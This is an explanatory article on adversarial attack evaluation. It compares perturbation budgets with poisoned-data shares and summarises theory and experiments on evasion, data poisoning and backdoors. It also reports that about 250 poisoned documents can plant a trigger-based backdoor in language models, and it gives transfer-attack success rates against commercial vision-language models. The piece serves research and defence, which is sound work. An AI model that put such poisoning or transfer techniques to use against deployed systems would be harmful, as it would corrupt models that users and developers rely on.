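# Perturbation Size and Poisoned Share in Adversarial Attack Evaluation, and Which Threat Models Are Realistic

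## What the two budgets measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. These systems are trained and then deployed. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Each example usually has a label, such as "boat" for a photograph of a boat. During deployment, the model makes predictions about new inputs. Researchers imitate deployment by testing the model on examples they kept out of training.

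In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model errs on it, without changing the model. For example, a spammer might pad an email with harmless words to get it past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the model itself is faulty. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace evasion of spam filters to work from 2004. They date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

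Some poisoning attacks aim to raise a model's overall error rate, and others aim to get one particular input misclassified. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The 2017 BadNets attack added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker has to change the training data to create the backdoor and then change a test input to activate it. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

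To test any of these attacks, a researcher has to specify a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of security is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can always win. If a defence claims to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

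The attacker's goal might be any error or one specific error. A malware author, for example, wants malicious programs to pass as benign and has no use for the opposite mistake. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. An attacker without white-box access can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, computing the attack on it, and trying the result on the real target. Researchers often assume white-box access even when no real attacker would have it, because it shows the worst case. Capability covers what the attacker can change, and the two budgets limit how much.

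### How far one input may move

Call the original input x and the altered one x′. The difference between them, δ = x′ − x, is the perturbation. A perturbation budget is the rule

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for some way of measuring size and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. Without such a rule the exercise loses its point: an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, and a classifier that changed its answer would be right to do so. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two practical reasons for the limit. It keeps the altered input valid (no pixel can be brighter than the maximum), and it stands in for the attacker's wish to go undetected. Researchers dispute whether real attackers keep to small budgets, and Carlini and colleagues themselves grant that the match with real threats is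 imperfect.

Everything then depends on how one measures size. Image researchers mostly use three distances. The ℓ∞ distance ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the root. The ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels changed. Take an image of only three grey pixels, with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and alter it in three ways:

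| Change to the pixels | New values | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8 | 108, 158, 208 | 8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| +8, −6, 0 | 108, 144, 200 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0, 0, −60 | 100, 150, 140 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8 permits the changes in the top two rows and forbids the one in the bottom row, while an ℓ0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that ℓ0 limits the number of altered pixels but not how much they change, so even a tiny ℓ0 budget allows an obvious white dot. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel changes but lets the attacker alter every pixel in the image.

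The ℓ2 distance also grows with image size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If an attacker shifts each value by 8, the ℓ∞ distance is 8, while the ℓ2 distance is about 443, or 1.74 once all values are divided by 255. The same shift on an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of 12.2 on that scale. An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size. Most of the image experiments on evasion and poisoning use ℓ∞.

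Perturbation budgets are easy to confuse because the same budget has a different number on each pixel scale. A common budget is ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Many papers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and the same budget becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that turning a pixel from fully on to fully off on this scale is a change of 1.0, not 255. Some models take pixel values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the same budget becomes about 0.063. The software package *Foolbox* (2017) avoids this problem by dividing every value by the width of the allowed range before measuring anything.

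Papers differ in whether they state ε as an absolute change or as a fraction of the pixel range. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) scales pixels from −1 to 1 but states ε as a fraction of that range. Its ε = 0.1 therefore allows an absolute change of up to 0.2, or about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Someone who read 0.1 as an absolute change would calculate about 13 steps and think the attack half as strong as it was.

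### How much of the data may change

If a training set has N examples and the attacker controls k of them, k is the poison count and α = k/N is the poisoned share. Many papers also write ε for the poisoned share, which can cause mistakes. Altering 500 images takes the attacker the same work in a small dataset as in a large one, but the poisoned share differs greatly. It is 1% in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, and 0.005% in a collection of 10 million images.

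At the other extreme are few-shot learners, models that have already trained on many tasks and can adapt to a new one from a handful of labelled examples, called the support set. They then classify a batch of unlabelled examples, the query set. As Oldewage and colleagues explain, altering a query image is ordinary evasion and altering a support image is poisoning, even though the main training ended long before. If a class has five support images, altering one poisons 20% of the support set for that class, a share that would be unrealistically large in a web-scale collection.

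The poisoned share also depends on whether it is measured against the class or the whole dataset. If the task in the last example has five classes, the altered image is 20% of its class but 4% of the support set. The same difference appears in large datasets. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) studies attacks in which all the poisoned images come from one class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 500 such images are 1% of the training set and 10% of their class. Under the definition, the attacker alters existing examples. If the attacker adds examples instead, the share is k/(N + k). This hardly matters for CIFAR-10, but it lowers the share in the five-image class from 20% to about 17%.

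For language models, the poisoned share can also be measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Documents vary in length, so the share of poisoned tokens can differ from the share of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each, 420,000 tokens in all. That number of tokens was 0.00016% of the training data for a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035%, more than twenty times the share, for a model with 600 million parameters.

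The poisoned share measures how much clean data dilutes the poison, and it is the natural unit for a defender who asks how contaminated a dataset is. The count of poisoned examples is closer to a measure of the attacker's effort, since somebody has to make each example and get it into the collection. Assuming a fixed share means assuming that the attacker's resources grow with the victim's dataset. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier work on language models assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. For the model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Their experiments suggest that the count can also matter more than the share for whether an attack succeeds.

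The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by how much of the training set they poison and classes anything up to 10% as a small amount. This is perhaps fair for a curated collection of a few thousand images, but it doesn't help much with a training set of 260 billion tokens, where 10% is 26 billion tokens.

### Poisoning with and without a perturbation budget

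A poisoning attack can be limited by ε as well as α. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes bounded poisoning from arbitrary replacement. Under bounded poisoning, the attacker can alter up to k training examples, moving each input by at most ε. A separate limit applies to label changes. If the label limit is zero, the attacker can change only the inputs. If ε is zero, the attack is a label flip, which changes only the labels. Under arbitrary replacement, the attacker can replace up to k examples with anything, so ε doesn't apply and the only limit is the number or share of examples replaced.

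The perturbation budget matters most to poisoners who can't change the labels. In a clean-label attack, each altered example still carries the label that a human would give it. In De Gaspari and colleagues' example, a boat that an attacker has tampered with still looks like a boat, because the size of the change is limited. They report that an early method, which penalised large changes without forbidding them, did not guarantee clean labels in practice, so later versions impose a hard ℓ∞ cap.

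This restriction is realistic in some settings. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but the service labels it with its own antivirus tools. Clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker doesn't control the labels, typically need more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The bounded model is less realistic for web text, because someone who writes a new page can put anything on it. Souly and colleagues therefore let their attacker alter a fixed number of examples arbitrarily. Reporting the same poisoned share, such as 1%, doesn't make a result from bounded poisoning comparable to one from arbitrary replacement.

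### Success and detection

An evaluation also needs a rule for counting successes. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted, but an "attempt" may be a test image, a generated text or a whole training run. Some papers report lost accuracy instead. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 40%, Oldewage and colleagues would report a relative drop of 50%, while another paper might report a drop of 40 percentage points.

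Detection happens in three different places, and an attack that is invisible in one of them may be obvious in another.

If a person reviews the images, the perturbation budget affects whether an altered image looks wrong, and the poisoned share α affects whether the reviewer comes across one. Someone who inspects m images at random sees at least one poisoned image with a probability of about 1 − (1 − α)^m. For 100 inspected images, that is 63% when α is 1% and 0.5% when α is 0.005%. With only five support images, the reviewer can look at all of them.

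A data filter may flag a poisoned example even when people can't see the change, because filters usually search for examples that differ from their neighbours, often in a network's internal representation of the data. How the poisoned share affects filters is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues write that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and they describe a trade-off between success and detectability. De Gaspari and colleagues hold that filters which look for departures from the majority work only while the poisoned share is low. Both could be true, because a handful of poisoned examples may leave too faint a pattern to find, while a very large number may start to look like the majority.

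Finally, testing the trained model may reveal the attack. Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere shows up in routine checks. A backdoored model is designed to pass these checks by behaving normally on every input without the trigger, so the defender has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Evasion doesn't change the model, so a defender can only detect it at the input.

Attacks also differ in how long they must stay hidden. An evasion attack may need to go unnoticed only while a filter makes its decision. Poisoned web pages have to survive until someone collects them, then through cleaning, training and testing, and a backdoor has to last until the attacker uses it. Evidence that a pair of budgets is realistic must therefore show that a real attacker could get that much access, succeed with it, and escape notice for long enough.

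## What theory says about the reach of each budget

The simplest results about the two budgets come from calculating how far an attacker can move a sum or an average. A perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change each term of the sum, while a poisoned share limits the fraction of the average that the attacker controls.

### Small changes add up over many inputs

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) started from a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. If an attacker changes the input by δ, the score changes by

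w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can flip the classifier's answer whenever the score is less than ε‖w‖₁ from zero.

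A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, so ‖w‖₁ is about 150.5. With a budget of 8/255 per value, the attacker can move the score by about 4.7. An image with a score of 3 would drop to −1.7, though no value would change by more than about 3% of its range. If the attacker moved each value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.012. The deliberate change is about 388 times as effective, a ratio equal to the square root of 150,528. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the ratio would be about 55. With an ℓ0 budget of one value, the attacker could shift the score by at most 0.001.

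Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives how fast the model's error changes with each input value. It then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. The method relies on a linear approximation of the network, which gets worse as ε grows.

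The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the weights or has a good substitute for them. It doesn't show that larger images are always easier to attack, because ‖w‖₁ stays the same if a model has twice as many inputs and weights half as large. Whether a budget of 8/255 is enough against a deployed classifier depends on the classifier's weights and scores, so researchers have to measure it.

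### How far poisoned examples move an average

Many learning methods average something over the training examples. Suppose there are N examples and the attacker alters k = αN of them, moving each by a distance of at most r. The sum of the examples changes by at most kr, so their mean changes by at most

kr/N = αr

The attacker reaches this limit by moving all k examples in the same direction. The size of the shift in the mean then depends only on the product of the two budgets. Raising every pixel by 8 brightness steps in 1% of the images raises the mean by 0.08 steps, and so does raising every pixel by 1 step in 8% of them. If a few-shot learner has five support images for a class, an attacker who alters one of them can move the mean of the five by a fifth of r.

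The distance r has to be measured in the space the learner averages over, which for some learners is a network's internal representations rather than pixels. As in the linear calculation above, many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a representation, so a small ε can produce a large r.

If nothing limits r, an attacker can shift the mean by any amount with one example, however small its share of the data. Moving one of N examples by a distance R moves the mean by R/N, so a shift of s takes R = Ns. With a million examples, moving one of them by a million shifts the mean by 1. Real data often have a natural range, however, which limits the shift. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an attacker who can replace a share α of the images with anything can't move the mean brightness of a pixel by more than 255α.

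The product rule also depends on the learner using a mean. A median, for example, can withstand a minority of arbitrarily extreme values. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples, and a single extreme example can produce an enormous change. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires gradient clipping to bound the effect of arbitrary examples. Clipping caps the size of each example's contribution at κ. Replacing one example can then change its contribution by at most 2κ, and replacing n examples in a batch of b moves the average by at most 2κn/b. This bound is again a product, with κ in place of r and n/b as the poisoned share of the batch.

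### The limit on learning under malicious errors

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) asked how large a share of arbitrary examples any learning algorithm could tolerate. In their model, an adversary replaces each training example with probability α and chooses both the input and the label.

Suppose two possible rules for labelling data agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share e of natural data. Clean examples of this input arrive at a rate of (1 − α)e and carry the correct label. The adversary spends the whole budget on the same input with the other label, so these examples arrive at a rate of α. If α = (1 − α)e, both labels are equally common and the data look the same whichever rule is correct. Any algorithm will then get this input wrong under at least one of the rules, and collecting more data won't help. Solving for α gives

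α = e/(1 + e)

Once the poisoned share reaches this level, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below e. A poisoned share of 1% can therefore force an error rate of about 1.01% on even the best algorithm, and a share of 10% can force 11.1%. Ordinary training may do much worse. The limit concerns errors averaged over natural inputs, so it is little help in assessing attacks that target one particular input.

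### Guarantees stated in counts

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that poisoning up to a given amount can't change a particular prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021), for example, bases its certificate on voting. The defender uses a fixed rule to split the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Each example that the attacker adds or removes affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

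Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 620 votes for "boat" and 380 for "plane". Each vote the attacker switches from boat to plane reduces the lead of 240 by two. After 119 switched votes, boat still wins by 501 to 499, and one more produces a tie. The prediction is therefore safe against any 119 additions or removals, whatever the added examples contain. Replacing an example counts as a removal and an addition, which may affect two different parts, so the certificate covers only 59 replacements.

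With the same votes, the limit stays at 119 regardless of dataset size. A larger dataset helps if the defender uses it to train more models. But splitting CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves each model with only 50 images, which hurts accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate may be no more than 0.1% of the dataset.

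The 2024 method of Sosnin and colleagues certifies a single model against poisoning that changes up to n examples, each by a bounded amount, so it covers both budgets. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and these contain all the values that a permitted attack could produce. At each training step, it calculates how much the n most damaging examples could change the update and widens the limits accordingly. If every model within the final limits makes the same prediction, that prediction is certified.

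The certificate can be much too pessimistic, because the method picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, and no real attacker could poison different examples for different parameters. The count n applies to each batch rather than the whole dataset. On a small artificial dataset, allowing five label changes gave limits about as wide as allowing 200 bounded input changes. On retinal scans with 6,000 images per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning once the attacker could alter more than about 500 images by more than 0.02. The method can't rule out an attack that does this much damage, but that doesn't show that one exists. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method never beat Deep Partition Aggregation, though Deep Partition Aggregation needed 3,000 models.

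Exact answers are possible only for tiny problems so far. In their 2026 work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues encoded the whole training process as one optimisation problem and looked for the worst possible attack, using linear models and 80 to 320 training examples. With 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. These proofs also assume a fixed starting point and a fixed order of training data.

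### Budgets that grow more slowly than the dataset

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies an attacker who knows which test input the model will face and poisons the training data to make the model get it wrong. This attacker can prepare a different poisoned dataset for each test input, which makes it stronger than the attacker in Kearns and Li's model, who has to do damage across all test inputs with a single poisoned dataset.

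Their main result depends on how the number of replaced examples, b, grows with the size of the training set, m. If b grows more slowly than m, any class of rules learnable from clean data is still learnable under attack, and the learner can certify its predictions. If b grows in proportion to m, the attacker can push the expected error rate towards 100% in some learning problems.

Part of the proof uses a very simple defence against an attacker who can't predict the learner's random choices. The learner picks k = √(m/b) training examples at random and ignores the rest. The chance that the sample contains any poison is at most kb/m, which equals √(b/m). For an attacker with a fixed count and one with a fixed share, this gives:

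| Training examples | Poisoned examples | Sample size | Largest chance of including poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1,000 (0.1%) | about 32 | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 100,000 (0.1%) | about 32 | 3.2% |

As the dataset grows, the sample gets larger and cleaner if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of examples, but a larger dataset doesn't help at all if the attacker can poison a fixed share. If the attacker knows the random choices, Gao and colleagues use a majority vote over separate parts of the data, much like the defence with 1,000 models.

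The attacker's threshold also depends on the number of input values, d. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the learner has to output a single linear classifier, the number of poisoned examples has to grow more slowly than m/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, that divides the threshold by 100.

The positive result assumes that the clean data are independent samples and that some rule in the hypothesis class gives all of them the correct label. The result is also about learners designed to resist poisoning, whereas companies normally train one model on all their data. In experiments with ordinary learners, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Two standard ways of reducing overfitting didn't help.

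### Why a fixed number of examples can still plant a backdoor

The positive result seems at first to conflict with the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. A fixed count grows more slowly than the dataset, so the theorem might seem to imply safety.

The theorem, however, applies to the error rate on test inputs drawn from clean data. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every billion natural inputs. A model that fails on every input with the trigger has an error rate only one billionth higher. The attacker supplies the trigger at test time, so the model can satisfy the theorem and still have a perfectly reliable backdoor. Gao and colleagues set backdoors aside for this reason.

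Dilution also works differently for a rare trigger. If ten clean documents contain the trigger phrase and the attacker adds 250 poisoned ones, the attacker controls 96% of the examples that show the model how to respond to it. Adding a billion documents without the phrase lowers the overall poisoned share but leaves the 96% unchanged. This calculation suggests why the number of poisoned documents could matter more than their share, but it doesn't predict how many an attacker needs.

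A voting defence could in principle stop such a backdoor, since 250 added documents can change at most 250 votes on any input, including one with the trigger. But the defender would need more than 500 separately trained language models, and most of them would have to agree on how to respond to the trigger.

### How clean performance falls as the share grows

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measure how much poisoning harms a language model on ordinary text by the relative increase in its perplexity over a matching model trained on clean data. Perplexity is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token.

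For smooth models, there is a proof that the damage should grow as α², where α is the poisoned share of the training data. Training on clean data ends at a minimum of the loss, where any small change to the parameters makes performance worse. Poisoning moves the parameters away from that minimum by a distance roughly proportional to α. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the poisoned share roughly quadruples the damage.

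Their experiments didn't follow this rule. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned chats. Each chat had a trigger in the user's message and either gibberish or French text in the reply. The damage on clean text scaled roughly as a power of α, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. It reportedly started near 1, then fell in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

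Extrapolating from large shares to small ones depends heavily on the power. If the share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the damage falls 10,000-fold under the square law but only 100-fold if the power is 1. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most backdoor research does, and they say small shares need more experiments.

To explain the fractional powers, they drop the assumption of smoothness. In their simplified model, rare extreme examples carry useful information, and the learner clips values above some level τ. Lowering τ limits the poison's influence but discards more of that information. At the best compromise, the damage grows as α^(2 − 2/q) if every feature has plenty of clean examples, and as α^(q/(q + 2)) if the number of features grows along with the number of examples. Here q describes how quickly extreme values become rare. For q = 2, the powers are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the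 poisoned share α 100-fold reduces the damage 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second.

With plenty of data, the poison's influence on each feature depends on the product ατ, just as the shift in a mean depends on αr. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature when data is scarce and the feature has few clean examples.

These powers are exact only for the simplified model. To connect it to language models, Halder and colleagues assume that the length of training happens to fall near the point where the fractional power appears. Measurements on one model of about 168 million parameters support another assumption, that some directions in the parameter space are extremely flat. The theory doesn't predict whether a backdoor works, because Halder and colleagues measure damage on clean text.

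### Limiting the attacker's time instead

All of these guarantees need some limit on the number or share of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi point out that such a limit may not exist, since an attacker can keep posting pages or open more accounts. Their temporal threat model allows any number of poisoned examples but limits when the attacker can act. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted. If collection ends at the end of December and the attacker is active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

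Their defence trains a new model every period on recent data only, then takes a majority vote among the latest models. Suppose 24 monthly models vote and the attack began three months before the end, so only the newest three can be poisoned. If the other 21 split 14 to 7, the attacker can raise the losing side to at most 10, and the prediction stands however many documents the attacker posted. A limit on duration protects somewhat less, because models trained on overlapping months share the same poison. If each model uses three months of data, one poisoned month can affect three models.

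This approach requires timestamps that the attacker can't set. A defender can use the date a collector first saw an example, but a date printed on a web page may be false. The guarantee weakens the longer an attacker has been active, and it disappears if the attacker has been active throughout the period the models cover. Wang and Feizi built their benchmark from news headlines published between 2012 and 2017, where monthly retraining is easy. The defense doesn't protect a language model trained once on years of web text, because there are no monthly models to vote.

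### When poisoned examples become separable

The share and the distance also affect whether a data filter can find the poison. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) take a network's internal representations of all the examples with the same label, find the direction in which these vary most, and remove the examples that lie farthest from the mean along that direction.

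Suppose the clean and poisoned examples each have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, and their means are a distance Δ apart. Mixing the two groups adds α(1 − α)Δ² to the variance along the line between the means. If this is large enough compared with σ², the direction of greatest variation points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all of the poisoned examples from the clean ones if α is below one half and

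Δ² ≥ 6σ²/α

When 10% of a class is poisoned, the means have to be about 7.7σ apart. The required distance rises to 24.5σ at 1% and about 346σ at 0.005%. This fits Vassilev and colleagues' remark that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data.

The condition also shows why an attacker might prefer many small changes to a few large ones. The shift in the mean depends on αΔ, but the guarantee of separation depends on αΔ². An attacker who wants to move the mean by 0.5σ could poison 1% of the class at a distance of 50σ or 10% at a distance of 5σ. With 1% poisoned, αΔ² is 25σ², well above the threshold of 6σ², and the filter is certain to work. With 10% poisoned, it is 2.5σ², and the guarantee no longer applies, although the filter might still succeed. However, a person checking images at random would be ten times as likely to draw a poisoned one each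 time with 10% poisoned as with 1%.

The proof takes the distance between the two groups as given. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to design examples whose representations stay close to the clean ones, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the backdoor would still work.

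## Experiments on perturbation size at test time: success and visibility to people

The fast gradient sign method changes an image by the full perturbation budget in one step. Projected gradient descent, the usual white-box attack on images, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

### Searching inside the ε-ball

The ε-ball is the set of all images that the budget allows. The search works as follows:

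1. Add a small random change to the original image, staying inside the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's error at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step η in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step until the planned number of steps is used up.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one round of this as

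δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + η · sign(∇L(x + δₜ₋₁)))

where L is the model's error, "sign" keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, and "proj" is the fourth step above.

If a pixel has a brightness of 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the allowed range is 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative. If so, the next step takes it down to 106. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses typical settings: a budget of 8/255, steps of about 2/255 and 100 iterations. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the range, so most of the iterations correct earlier moves.

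The fourth step has to measure the change from the original image. In 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that cut one defence's accuracy to near zero. Their code ran up to 20 rounds of projected gradient descent and started each round from the previous round's output, so each round could add another 8/255, for a total of up to 160/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. With the 8/255 limit enforced on the total change, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. However, Fort, who had helped design the defence, tested a stronger version than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, so this result doesn't show how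 well their attack would have worked with correct code.

### Robust accuracy and the 8/255 convention

Robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attack can perturb them by up to ε. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack also count as failures. Measured robust accuracy may be too high, because the attack can miss a perturbation within this limit that would cause an error.

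Researchers therefore run several attacks and count an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the images, robust accuracy is 60% under either one alone, but 20% under both if they succeed on entirely different images. The standard combination, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) point out in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* that this makes it harder for a defence to appear robust only because its gradients are uninformative.

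The usual perturbation budget for small images became 8/255 mostly because researchers reused it to keep their results comparable. Madry and colleagues used this budget, equal to 8 brightness steps, for CIFAR-10 in 2017, in the work that made projected gradient descent popular. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later adopted 8/255 as a fixed test condition for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255.

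In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examines the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's 8/255 track. The most robust classifies 93.6% of the test images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack overturns about 20% of its correct answers. Progress has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74% in 2024, after training on 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel also finds that the robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

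A single figure at 8/255 hides how early ordinary models fail. Redgrave and Czajka ran AutoAttack at four budgets on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 200 bird species, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that an attack has already altered. These are the percentages of images classified correctly:

| Images and training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
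|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
| Birds, ordinary | 73.72 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Birds, adversarial | 34.63 | 27.79 | 22.19 | 13.37 | 4.59 |

An attacker with full access to an ordinary bird classifier can fool it by changing each pixel value by no more than one brightness step. The classifier fails at a smaller ε than CIFAR-10 classifiers do. Its images are larger, so this fits the argument that many small changes add up, but telling 200 bird species apart is also harder than sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes.

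Adversarially trained models also lose accuracy as the budget rises above 8/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for a small network trained with projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy is 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Always guessing the same class would score 10%, since the dataset has ten equally common classes.

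### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Outsiders can't calculate gradients for most commercial models, so they need transfer attacks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one, M-Attack-V2, on current vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attack alters an ordinary photograph until four public image encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers, represent it much like a target picture of something else. If the attack transfers, the commercial model describes the target instead of the photograph.

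The earlier M-Attack compared one random crop of the photograph with one random crop of the target at each step. Many encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so even a small shift of the crop changes the contents of every patch. As a result, the gradients from successive crops pointed in almost unrelated directions. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops per step and aims at two extra pictures that resemble the target. The similarity between successive gradients rose from about 0 to about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction.

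Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures and up to 300 steps. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each answer matched the target. In the experiment that varied ε, M-Attack-V2 had these success rates:

| Commercial model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
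| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

Perturbation sizes (ε) are given in brightness steps. An attacker needs a larger perturbation against these models than against an ordinary classifier with known parameters, but the size required varies a lot between companies' models. Grok 4.7 was more vulnerable at ε = 4 than GPT-6 Astra was at ε = 8. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Zhao and colleagues tested only at ε = 16, gave the attacker's answer in 97% of attempts.

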